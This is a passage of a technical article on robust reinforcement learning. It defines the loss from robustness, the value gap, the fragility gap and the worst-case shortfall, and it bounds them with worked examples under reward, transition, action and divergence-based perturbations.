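# How much return a reinforcement learning policy gives up for robustness: bounds and what they depend on

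## Robust policies and what counts as their loss

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from reward how to act. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. A policy that does well in its training simulator may do badly outside it, because sensors drift, motors slip, and probabilities estimated from old records are off by a few points. Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best under the worst disturbance within a stated range.

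This protection can reduce reward even when no disturbance comes. A robot that takes short steps in case the floor is wet is also slow on a dry floor. Several theorems bound how much reward a policy can lose through such caution, but they bound different quantities, and papers use words like "gap", "loss" and "price" for all of them.

### The decision problem and its adversary

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. Both depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then the expected discounted sum

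$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If each reward is at most 1, the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. As Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability at each step that the process stops and yields no further reward.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return of $\pi$ when the process starts in $s$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The best achievable value function $V^*$ solves the Bellman equation:

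$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the optimal action-value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting two different guesses for $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the guesses. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a single solution from any starting guess, and a policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every state.

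Now add an adversary. Let $U$ be the perturbation set, and $J(\pi,u)$ the return of $\pi$ under perturbation $u$. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in U}\ J(\pi,u).$$

The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then sees it and picks the most damaging $u$ in the set. The agent wants the policy that does best against its own worst-case $u$. The adversary can tamper with four things.

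The adversary may alter what the agent sees. In the model that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment evolves from the true one. The adversary may instead tamper with actions, so that the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, tested a mild form of this on a small grid of ice and water, where a random action replaced the chosen one at some steps. Rewards can also be uncertain. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, let the running cost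 of an ageing machine lie anywhere in an interval around its nominal value. Finally, the adversary may alter the transition probabilities, for instance by shifting a probability mass of up to $\sigma$ from good next states to bad ones, which is a perturbation of total-variation radius $\sigma$.

The theory began with transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces robust Markov decision processes back to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, but the modern form dates from two articles, by Iyengar (2005) in *Mathematics of Operations Research* and by El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) in *Operations Research*. Their motive was the same. Transition probabilities come from data, the estimates contain errors, and optimal policies can be very sensitive to those errors. Their remedy was a robust Bellman equation, in which the adversary moves inside the recursion:

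$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions open to the adversary after action $a$ in state $s$. An earlier conference paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for sets based on Kullback-Leibler divergence the inner minimum reduces to a search over one variable, so that the robust problem costs little more to solve than the ordinary one. The technical report behind the other article, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), made explicit the condition under which the equation gives the true worst case: the set must be rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. Iyengar also proved that, against a policy that acts the same way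 at every visit to a state, an adversary gains nothing by changing its probabilities from one visit to the next.

### Four returns and the distances between them

Let $J_0(\pi)$ be the nominal return of a policy $\pi$, when nothing is perturbed, and let $J_U(\pi)$ be its worst-case return over the set $U$. Let $\pi^0$ be a policy with the best nominal return and $\pi^R$ a robust policy, meaning one with the best worst-case return. Each of these two policies has a nominal and a worst-case return, and the quantities that matter are differences between these four returns.

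- The loss from robustness is $J_0(\pi^0) - J_0(\pi^R)$: what the robust policy gives up on an undisturbed day.
- The value gap is $J_0(\pi^0) - J_U(\pi^R)$: the best nominal return minus the best worst-case return.
- The fragility gap of a policy $\pi$ is $J_0(\pi) - J_U(\pi)$: what the adversary can take from that one policy.
- The worst-case shortfall of the nominal policy is $J_U(\pi^R) - J_U(\pi^0)$: what a designer who ignored robustness gives up under attack.

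Only the loss from robustness is a price of caution. The shortfall is closer to the opposite, since it measures what caution buys.

The names used in the literature do not reliably show which quantity is being measured. Andam and colleagues prove bounds on a "performance gap", which is the fragility gap. Keeping this gap small is useful, but a policy that ignores its observations has a fragility gap of zero under false observations and may still be a terrible policy. Panaganti and Kalathil's "Robustness Gap" theorem is about the worst-case shortfall. They construct a problem with two possible models in which the nominal policy's shortfall is at least $c/(1-\gamma)$ for some positive constant $c$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no shortfall can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so up to a constant factor the nominal policy does as badly in the worst case as any policy could. This result supports robust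 training but does not show how much return it gives up. The "robust policy losses" in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) are also worst-case shortfalls. In three small test models, the policies planned for the reference model fell short of the best worst-case average reward by 2, 37/40 and 0.3. The "statistical price of robustness" in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a number of extra data samples, not an amount of lost return.

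Some experiments report both the loss and the shortfall, which can differ greatly in size. Iyengar generated random stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the agent chooses each period to stop and collect a reward or continue at a penalty. The adversary could choose each state's transition probabilities from a confidence region around their estimates. At 95% confidence, the robust policy gave up roughly 15% of the nominal return, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the non-robust policy. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states, and calls the experiments preliminary.

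Control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs show a similar pattern. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) compares robust and nominal controllers on ten random instances per dimension. In five dimensions, the robust controllers' cost was on average 0.090 higher under nominal dynamics and 0.227 lower at the worst point of a grid of perturbations. In two dimensions, at one robustness setting, the increase was 0.008 and the reduction was 0.080. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, found almost no loss when the nominal noise distribution was correct, and a large reduction in worst-case cost. These results are encouraging, but random instances don't represent the hard cases that a theorem has to cover.

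### Why the value gap limits the loss

Suppose the unperturbed case belongs to the set $U$, so that the adversary is free to do nothing. Then the four returns fall into a fixed order:

$$J_0(\pi^0)\ \ge\ J_0(\pi^R)\ \ge\ J_U(\pi^R)\ \ge\ J_U(\pi^0).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\pi^0$ has the best nominal return of all policies, and the right-hand one because $\pi^R$ has the best worst-case return of all policies. The inequality in the middle is where the supposition does its work. The worst-case return of $\pi^R$ is a minimum over $U$, the nominal return of $\pi^R$ is one of the numbers in that minimum, and a minimum is never larger than any of its entries. So the robust policy earns, on an undisturbed day, at least the best worst-case return. Subtract both sides of this from $J_0(\pi^0)$ and the result is

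$$\underbrace{J_0(\pi^0) - J_0(\pi^R)}_{\text{loss from robustness}}\ \le\ \underbrace{J_0(\pi^0) - J_U(\pi^R)}_{\text{value gap}}\ \le\ \underbrace{J_0(\pi^0) - J_U(\pi^0)}_{\text{fragility gap of } \pi^0}.$$

The argument makes no assumptions about states, rewards or discounting, and it holds whichever of the four things the adversary tampers with. It also shows that the value gap overstates the loss by exactly $J_0(\pi^R) - J_U(\pi^R)$, the robust policy's fragility gap.

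The right-hand end of the chain is useful in practice because bounding it doesn't require knowing the robust policy, which is often hard to compute and harder to describe. It requires only a bound on how much the worst perturbation can reduce the return of the ordinary optimal policy. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a bound of this form for long-run average reward instead of discounted return. Some nominal optimal policy has a worst-case average reward within $\sigma H_0$ of the best nominal average reward, where $\sigma$ is the radius of the set and $H_0$ is a quantity that depends on the model. The value gap is then at most $\sigma H_0$, and so is the loss. The result also implies that a designer who can tolerate an error of $\sigma H_0$ can solve the ordinary problem instead of the robust one.

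Xu and Mannor's machine-maintenance problem is an example of how loose the chain can be in practice. They plot nominal cost against worst-case cost for every compromise between the two, and the ends of the curve give all four numbers. Because these are costs, the order reverses. The nominal policy costs about 16.79 nominally and 29.28 at worst, and the robust policy costs about 18.76 nominally and 25.68 at worst. The loss from robustness is therefore 1.97, the value gap is 8.89, and the nominal policy's fragility gap is 12.49. The value gap overstates the loss by a factor of about 4.5. The difference between them, 6.92, is the robust policy's own fragility gap, which arises because that policy still runs the machine some of the time and the adversary can raise the running cost whenever it does.

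### A risky action and a safe one

A problem with one real decision shows that the loss and the value gap can differ in some cases and be equal in others. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. In the only state where the agent has a choice, a risky action gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, but at each step the adversary may divert the agent, with probability up to $\sigma$, to an absorbing state that gives no reward. A safe action gives a reward of 8 once and ends the process, and the adversary cannot affect it.

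If nothing goes wrong, the risky action is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so it is the nominal optimum. Under attack its value $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9(1-\sigma)V$, because the stream of payments continues only with probability $1-\sigma$. Hence

$$V = \frac{1}{1-0.9(1-\sigma)},$$

which is 9.17 at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 6.90 at $\sigma = 0.05$. The robust policy takes the risky action as long as this exceeds 8, that is, as long as $0.1 + 0.9\sigma < 0.125$. The switch comes at $\sigma = 0.025/0.9$, or about 0.028.

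| σ | Best worst-case return | Loss from robustness | Value gap | Fragility gap of the risky policy | Worst-case shortfall of the risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 8.47 | 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.10 | 1.10 |

Below the switch, the robust and nominal policies are the same, so the robust policy gives up no return, yet the value gap is positive and grows with $\sigma$. Proving that the value gap must be large therefore doesn't prove that the robust policy gives up much return, which is easy to miss when a theorem gives a lower bound on "the gap".

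At the switch the loss jumps from 0 to 2, while the value gap reaches 2 without a jump. The two are equal from then on, because the safe policy has no fragility gap. The inequality between loss and value gap is therefore tight, and improving it would require further assumptions about the problem. The jump also matters when tuning a robust method. At $\sigma = 0.03$ the designer gives up 2 units of nominal return for a guarantee that is only 0.13 better, whereas at $\sigma = 0.05$ the same loss improves the guarantee by 1.10.

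### When the unperturbed case is outside the set

Everything above requires that the adversary have the option of doing nothing. Without that option, the middle inequality can fail, and the value gap no longer bounds the loss from robustness. In a modified version of the example, every model in the set diverts the risky action with probability 0.05 and returns 8 for the safe action, but in the actual, unperturbed world the safe action returns only 3. The robust policy still takes the safe action, and its worst-case return is still 8. The value gap is $10 - 8 = 2$, but the loss from robustness is $10 - 3 = 7$. If the safe action returned 11 throughout the set, the value gap would be negative and the loss would still be 7.

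This happens when the designer builds the set from misleading data. In an exercise, Grand-Clément states that when the set is estimated from random observations, the probability that the robust policy earns at least the best worst-case return in the true model is no smaller than the probability that the set contains the true model. The bound on the loss, measured against the best return in the true model, holds with at least the same probability.

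Iyengar's regions have 95% confidence for each row of the transition matrix separately, not for the whole matrix. With 100 rows, and treating their errors as independent, the probability that every region contains the true row is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The 95% confidence level therefore does not apply to the inequality, although the inequality may well hold even if some regions do not contain the true row, since coverage is sufficient but not necessary for it. If "nominal" means the estimated model itself, this problem does not arise, because the estimate is at the centre of its own region.

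A set can also deliberately exclude the unperturbed case, for example when a simulator adds noise of at least some minimum strength at every step. A policy trained this way may perform arbitrarily badly without noise, even if it performs very well with it.

### What the size of a bound depends on

The chain of inequalities reduces the comparison of two policies to how far returns can fall under perturbation. Numerical bounds on that fall depend on the conditions placed on the model, the class of policies and value functions, and the radius of the perturbation set.

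Conditions on the model include the discount factor, the range of the rewards, and, in continuous state spaces, how smoothly rewards and transitions vary. The risky action shows what the discount factor alone can do. For general $\gamma$ its fragility gap is

$$\frac{\gamma\sigma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, this is 0.83 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 49.7 out of a possible 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. One diversion in a hundred steps therefore reduces the return by about a twelfth for an agent that looks about ten steps ahead, and by about half for one that looks about a hundred steps ahead.

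The class of policies matters because both maxima in the value gap are taken over it. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a state that pays 1 and the other to a state that pays 0, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. Two models are possible, which differ in which action is the good one, and the adversary must keep to one model throughout. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that knows the model earns 4.74. A policy that must behave the same way at every visit does best in the worst case by tossing a coin each time, which earns 2.37. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see which state follows, and choose the good action from then on, which earns 4.29. The loss from robustness is therefore 2.37 without memory and 0.45 with it, whichever model is nominal. Limits on how sharply a policy may respond to its input, or on how well a function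 can approximate $V$, enter the bounds in the same way.

The radius has the most direct effect. In the risky and safe example, the value gap below the switch is $90\sigma/(1+9\sigma)$, which is close to $90\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is small. Most general bounds also multiply the radius by a constant from the model, so they keep growing with the radius even when the actual loss does not. In this example, the actual loss stays at 2 for every $\sigma$ above 0.028 because the safe action is always available.

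## Errors in transition probabilities, actions and rewards in finite models

With finitely many states and actions, a short proof bounds the fragility gap of the nominal optimal policy, and that gap bounds the loss from robustness. Below, rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and the perturbation set contains the unperturbed model. The horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

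### Errors in the rewards

Rewards are the easy case, because changing them does not change where a fixed policy goes. If the adversary can move each reward by at most $c$, the policy still visits the same states with the same probabilities, and its return changes by at most

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.5, out of a possible 10. The value gap and the loss from robustness are also each at most 0.5.

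How much return the agent gives up, within this bound, depends on where the errors can occur. If the adversary can lower every reward by $c$, every policy loses the same amount in the worst case. The nominal policy is then also the robust one, and the loss is zero although the value gap is $c/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose instead that $\gamma = 0.9$ and one action gives a reward of 1 per step, which the adversary can reduce to 0.95, while another gives a certain 0.951. The robust policy chooses the certain reward and gives up 0.49 of nominal return, nearly the whole bound.

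### Errors in the transition probabilities

Wrong transition probabilities do change where a policy goes, and every wrong turn affects all later rewards.

Consider a single transition first. The nominal next-state distribution is $P_0$, and the adversary may replace it with any $P$ within total variation distance $\sigma$. The most damaging choice takes a probability mass of $\sigma$ away from the next states with the highest values and puts it on the state with the lowest. No unit of mass can lose more than the span of $V$ in the move, so

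$$\sum_{s'} \big(P_0(s') - P(s')\big)\, V(s')\ \le\ \sigma\,\mathrm{span}(V).$$

Now let $V_0$ be the value function of the nominal optimal policy in the nominal model, and $V_P$ the value function of that same policy when the transitions follow $P$. Both satisfy a Bellman equation with the same rewards, so the rewards cancel when we subtract one from the other. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\sum P V_0$ gives

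$$V_0(s) - V_P(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} (P_0 - P)(s'\mid s)\, V_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s)\,\big(V_0(s') - V_P(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the one-step damage, at most $\sigma\,\mathrm{span}(V_0)$. The second is an average of the differences at the next state, so it cannot exceed the largest difference over all states, $D$. Hence $D \le \gamma\sigma\,\mathrm{span}(V_0) + \gamma D$, and

$$D\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\sigma\,\mathrm{span}(V_0)}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

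Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so their span is at most the horizon, which gives the last inequality. The horizon therefore appears twice in the bound, once because a single diversion can lose the agent all its future return, and once because the adversary has a chance to divert it at every step.

In the earlier example of a risky action and a safe one, the risky action has value 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and the absorbing state has value 0, so the span is 10. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the bound is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 10/0.1 = 0.90$, and the exact value gap is 0.83. At $\sigma = 0.05$ the bound is 4.5, while the fragility gap is 3.10 and the actual loss is 2. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the bound is 18, which is uninformative because the agent can lose at most 10.

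### Why the squared horizon stays

This worst-case bound is the transition part of a standard result, the simulation lemma, and the $c/(1-\gamma)$ bound for rewards is the other part. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* why the transition bound is too large. The recursion adds a diverted probability mass of $\sigma$ at every step, as if none had been diverted earlier, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1.

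Their remedy is to follow the probability that the two models still share. At the start they share all of it. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\sigma$, so after $t$ steps they share at least $(1-\sigma)^t$. On the shared part the rewards are the same, and on the rest the agent can lose at most 1 per step. Therefore

$$D\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(1-(1-\sigma)^t\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)} = \frac{\gamma\sigma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)}.$$

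This equals the fragility gap of the risky action, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight with essentially the same example, a state that gives a reward of 1 forever in one model but in the other has some probability at each step of moving to a state with zero value.

| γ | σ | Recursive bound | Exact gap of the risky action | Largest possible return |
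|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.74 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 8.18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.01 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

The exact gap is the recursive bound multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)$. This factor is at least one half as long as $\gamma\sigma$ is no larger than $1-\gamma$, so for small errors the exact gap also scales with the squared horizon. When $\gamma\sigma$ is larger than $1-\gamma$, the recursive bound exceeds the largest possible return, while the exact gap approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ as $\sigma$ grows, which is the largest possible return minus the first reward.

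Lobel and Parr interpret the formula using the probability $1-\gamma$ that the process stops at each step, which the adversary raises to $1-\gamma(1-\sigma)$. The effect of an error $\sigma$ therefore depends on its size relative to $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 raises the stopping probability from 0.1 to 0.109, which has little effect on the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error raises it from 0.01 to 0.0199, nearly doubling it, so the agent loses half of its return.

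The loss from robustness can also grow with the square of the horizon, as the value gap does. If the safe action instead gives a reward of 0.918 per step forever, its return is 9.18 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With an error of one percentage point ($\sigma = 0.01$), the risky action's worst-case return is 9.17, so the robust policy chooses the safe action and gives up 0.82 of nominal return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\sigma$, the robust policy also chooses a safe action with a reward of 0.503 per step, and gives up 49.7 of a nominal return of 100.

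### An adversary who replaces actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) models an adversary that takes control with a fixed probability $q$ at each step and plays the worst available action. If the agent's policy is $\pi$ and the adversary's is $\bar\pi$, the executed actions follow the mixture $(1-q)\pi + q\bar\pi$. The adversary can choose $\bar\pi = \pi$, so the set of possible mixtures contains the unperturbed case and the chain of inequalities applies.

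An error in the agent's actions can be treated as an error in transition probabilities. With probability $1-q$ the next state comes from the distribution that the agent intended, and with probability $q$ it comes from another. The resulting distribution is within total variation distance $q$ of the intended one, so the earlier bounds apply with $\sigma$ at most $q$. If rewards depend only on the state, the action error changes nothing else.

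If they also depend on the action, the replaced action may pay less on the spot, which adds a reward error of up to $q$. Lobel and Parr's theorem covers both errors at once. For a reward error $c$ and a transition error $\sigma$ the bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-c}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)},$$

and with $c = \sigma = q$ this becomes

$$\frac{q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma q)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.01$ this bound is 0.92, slightly more than the 0.83 for transitions alone. It is attained when the good action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in place, while the bad action gives no reward and leads to an absorbing state with zero value. The agent's return under attack is then $0.99/0.109$, or 9.08.

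In many problems, though, an action adversary is much weaker than a transition adversary with $\sigma = q$, because it can only send the agent to states that some action leads to. In a corridor where every action moves the agent forward with the same reward, the action adversary cannot lower the return.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies the same adversary in tasks that run for a fixed number of steps, with a cap on the takeover probability. The number of steps, $T$, is the horizon. With rewards of at most 1 and no discounting, the argument from shared probability gives a fragility gap of at most $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-(1-q)^t)$. When $qT$ is small, this bound is close to $qT(T+1)/2$, so it still grows roughly with the square of the horizon. For ten steps and $q = 0.01$, the bound is 0.53.

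### Long-run average reward and the bias function

An agent that is diverted once while taking the risky action loses all future reward, but most mistakes are less severe. Suppose a diverted agent gets nothing for one step and then returns to where it was. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two states have values 100 and 99, so the span of $V$ is 1 instead of 100, and the recursive bound at $\sigma = 0.01$ falls from 99 to 0.99. The bound depends on how much return the agent loses before it recovers from a diversion, and in this model that loss does not depend on the horizon.

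The average-reward criterion brings this out, because it has no discount factor in the first place. The agent maximises its long-run reward per step, $g$. In place of the value function there is a bias function $h$, which solves

$$g + h(s) = \max_a\Big\{r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

All starting states have the same long-run average reward here, but their total rewards can differ, and $h(s) - h(s')$ is the extra total reward over the whole future from starting in $s$ instead of $s'$. The quantity $H_0$ in the bound $\sigma H_0$ is the larger of 1 and the smallest span among the bias functions that solve the equation.

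The proof in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* is the one-step argument again. Take the policy that picks a maximising action in every state. Replacing $P_0$ with any $P$ in the set lowers the right-hand side by at most $\sigma H_0$, so in every state

$$g - \sigma H_0 + h(s)\ \le\ r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s)\,h(s').$$

We now average both sides over the states, weighting each state by the long-run fraction of time the policy spends there under $P$. With these weights, $h$ has the same average over current states as over next states, so it cancels. This leaves $g - \sigma H_0$ on the left and the policy's average reward under $P$ on the right. The best worst-case average reward is therefore at most $\sigma H_0$ below the nominal optimum. The one-step error does not accumulate because the criterion is reward per step.

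A two-state model from the same paper illustrates $H_0$. In the good state, the agent earns 1 per step and stays there unless an adversary diverts it. In the other state, it earns nothing and returns with probability $1/H_0$ at each step, so it misses an average reward of $H_0$ before getting back. If the adversary diverts the agent from the good state with probability $\sigma$, the average reward falls from 1 to $1/(1+\sigma H_0)$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the drop is 0.091 for $H_0 = 10$, where the bound is 0.1, and 0.5 for $H_0 = 100$, where the bound is 1. In the discounted case, the risky action's exact gap, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to express it per step, has the same form as this drop, but $H_0$, the recovery time, is replaced by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which reflects how far the agent looks ahead.

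This also helps with discounted problems. A lemma in the paper implies that the span of the optimal discounted value function is at most $2H_0$ for every discount factor. Putting that into the recursive bound gives a value gap of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\sigma H_0}{1-\gamma},$$

with one factor of the horizon instead of two. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ in a model where mistakes take ten steps to repair, this is about a fiftieth of the general bound.

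These results assume that every policy, in every model in the set, eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. The original risky action violates this assumption because the agent can either stay in the good state forever or be stuck in the worthless one, so no single $g$ solves the bias equation. For any $\sigma$ above zero, the diversion eventually happens and the long-run average reward falls from 1 to 0, so no bound proportional to $\sigma$ can hold.

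### How the distance changes the exponent

So far the bounds have been linear in the radius when the radius is small. This depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. A common alternative to total variation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')},$$

and a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\kappa$ contains every $P$ whose divergence from $P_0$ is at most $\kappa$.

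To see what such an adversary can do in one step, multiply the probability of each next state by $1-\beta(V(s')-m)$, where $m$ is the nominal mean of $V$ and $\beta$ is small. Good outcomes become a little less likely and bad ones a little more. The mean of $V$ falls by $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$, while the divergence is only about $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)/2$. Setting the divergence equal to $\kappa$ gives $\beta = \sqrt{2\kappa/\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, and the mean falls by

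$$\sqrt{2\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}.$$

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves that no other choice of weights lowers the expected value of $V$ more, to first order, and that the next term in the expansion is proportional to $\kappa$. The most damaging weights are exponential in $V$, and the linear weights above approximate them. Applying the earlier recursion bounds the loss, to first order, by $\gamma\sqrt{2\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the largest variance that any transition of the nominal optimal policy produces. The bound grows as $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so halving it requires reducing the radius $\kappa$ to a quarter of its size.

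A Kullback-Leibler adversary can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already allows. The nominal risky action never diverts the agent, so this adversary cannot lower its return at any finite radius, whereas total variation errors of 0.01 lower its return by 0.83. A Kullback-Leibler set is therefore the wrong choice for a designer who worries about events that the model leaves out.

Suppose the nominal model already diverts the risky action with probability 0.01, which gives that action a return of 9.17 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A radius of $\kappa = 0.005$ lets the adversary raise the probability to about 0.021, and the return falls to 8.38. At a quarter of that radius, the probability rises to about 0.015 and the return falls to 8.78. The value gaps are 0.79 and 0.39, close to the predicted ratio of two. The safe action has a return of 8, so the robust policy chooses the risky action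 in both cases and gives up no return.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use Lam's expansion to replace the adversary's minimisation in the Bellman equation with a penalty of $\gamma\sqrt{2\kappa}$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. This lets an algorithm learn from one sampled transition at a time. They prove that the solution differs from the true robust action-values by at most $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ times its own span. In the example, at $\kappa = 0.005$, their equation gives 8.48, the true value is 8.38, and the theorem's error bound is 0.38. The proof holds only if $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\kappa}) < 1$, which requires a very small $\kappa$, below about 0.006 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and below about 0.00005 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Wang and Zhang regard this as a worst-case requirement and report that the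 approximation works for much larger $\kappa$ in many problems.

By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\kappa$ lies inside a total variation ball of radius $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, so all the earlier bounds hold at every radius with $\sigma = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$. The converted bounds are loose when bad outcomes are rare. In the example, $\kappa = 0.005$ corresponds to $\sigma = 0.05$, and the recursive bound is 4.1, while the true gap is 0.79.

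*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives the same square-root order for all smooth $\phi$-divergences, a family that measures distance through a convex function of the ratio of the two probabilities. For one member, the chi-square divergence, a formula that Panaganti and Kalathil take from Iyengar implies that the loss in one step is at most the square root of the product of the radius and the variance, for any radius.

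This is also partly because these divergences behave like squared distances near zero, so a radius of 0.005 is a bigger perturbation than it looks. If the adversary is instead penalized for each unit of divergence, *Worst-case sensitivity* finds that the damage is linear in the parameter that sets the penalty. Wasserstein balls, which account for the distance between states, need smoothness assumptions and belong with continuous state spaces.

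### Small changes in a known direction

All these bounds assume that the adversary picks the most damaging change. An engineer often has a particular change in mind, such as a rare breakdown that the model ignores, and wants to know whether it is worth modelling. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (Kern, Simroth and Zähle, 2019) addresses this question for problems with a finite number of steps, and was originally motivated by transport planning. It replaces the transition function $P$ with the mixture $(1-w)P + wQ$, where $Q$ describes the rare event and $w$ is a small weight, and computes the derivative of the optimal value at $w = 0$.

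If the agent takes the risky action for ten steps without discounting, and diversion is certain under $Q$, the return is $\sum_{t=0}^{9}(1-w)^t$. Its derivative at $w=0$ is $-45$, so a diversion probability of 0.01 should reduce the return by about 0.45. The exact reduction is 0.44.

Kern and colleagues give one derivative for an agent that re-optimises after the change and another for an agent that keeps its old policy. In a finite model with a single optimal policy, the two derivatives agree because the old policy remains optimal after a small enough change. The same reasoning applies to the loss from robustness. The robust policy's nominal return is at most $\gamma\sigma/(1-\gamma)^2$ below the optimum. If every other policy the designer might choose falls short by more than that, the robust policy must be the nominally optimal one, and the loss is zero.

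In the original example, the safe policy's nominal return is 2 below the optimum and the bound is $90\sigma$, so the loss must be zero for every $\sigma$ below 0.022. A designer could calculate this threshold from the bound and the two best nominal returns, without solving the robust problem. The robust choice actually switches to the safe policy at $\sigma = 0.028$.

### What the nominal policy risks

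A designer who ignores these errors can also lose return. In the example behind Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem, the nominal policy's worst-case shortfall is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss from robustness is also large.

There are two states, and the agent starts in state 0. Moving right from state 0 gives a reward of about $-1$ (precisely $-100\gamma/99$) and leads to state 1, where moving right gives a reward of 1. In the nominal model the agent then stays in state 1 and collects 1 at every step. In the alternative model it returns to state 0, so each round trip has a slightly negative discounted return. Moving left gives a reward of 0 in both models. The nominal policy always moves right, and its worst-case return is $-\gamma/(99(1-\gamma^2))$. The robust policy moves left, and its return is 0.

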